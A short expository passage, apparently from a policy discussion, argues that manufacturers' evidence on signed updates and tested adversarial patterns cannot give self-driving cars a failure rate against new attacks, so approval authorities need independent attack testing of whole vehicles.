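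Manufacturers can supply fairly solid evidence about software access, such as signed updates that keep a backdoored controller file out of the car. They can also show that a car withstood a particular set of adversarial patterns in the street, such as signs, projections and false objects. Neither kind of evidence gives a failure rate against an attacker who studies the finished car and designs a new pattern for it. An approval authority would have to let independent testers attack the complete vehicle to estimate that rate, and measure its path and braking as well as what its cameras recognise.
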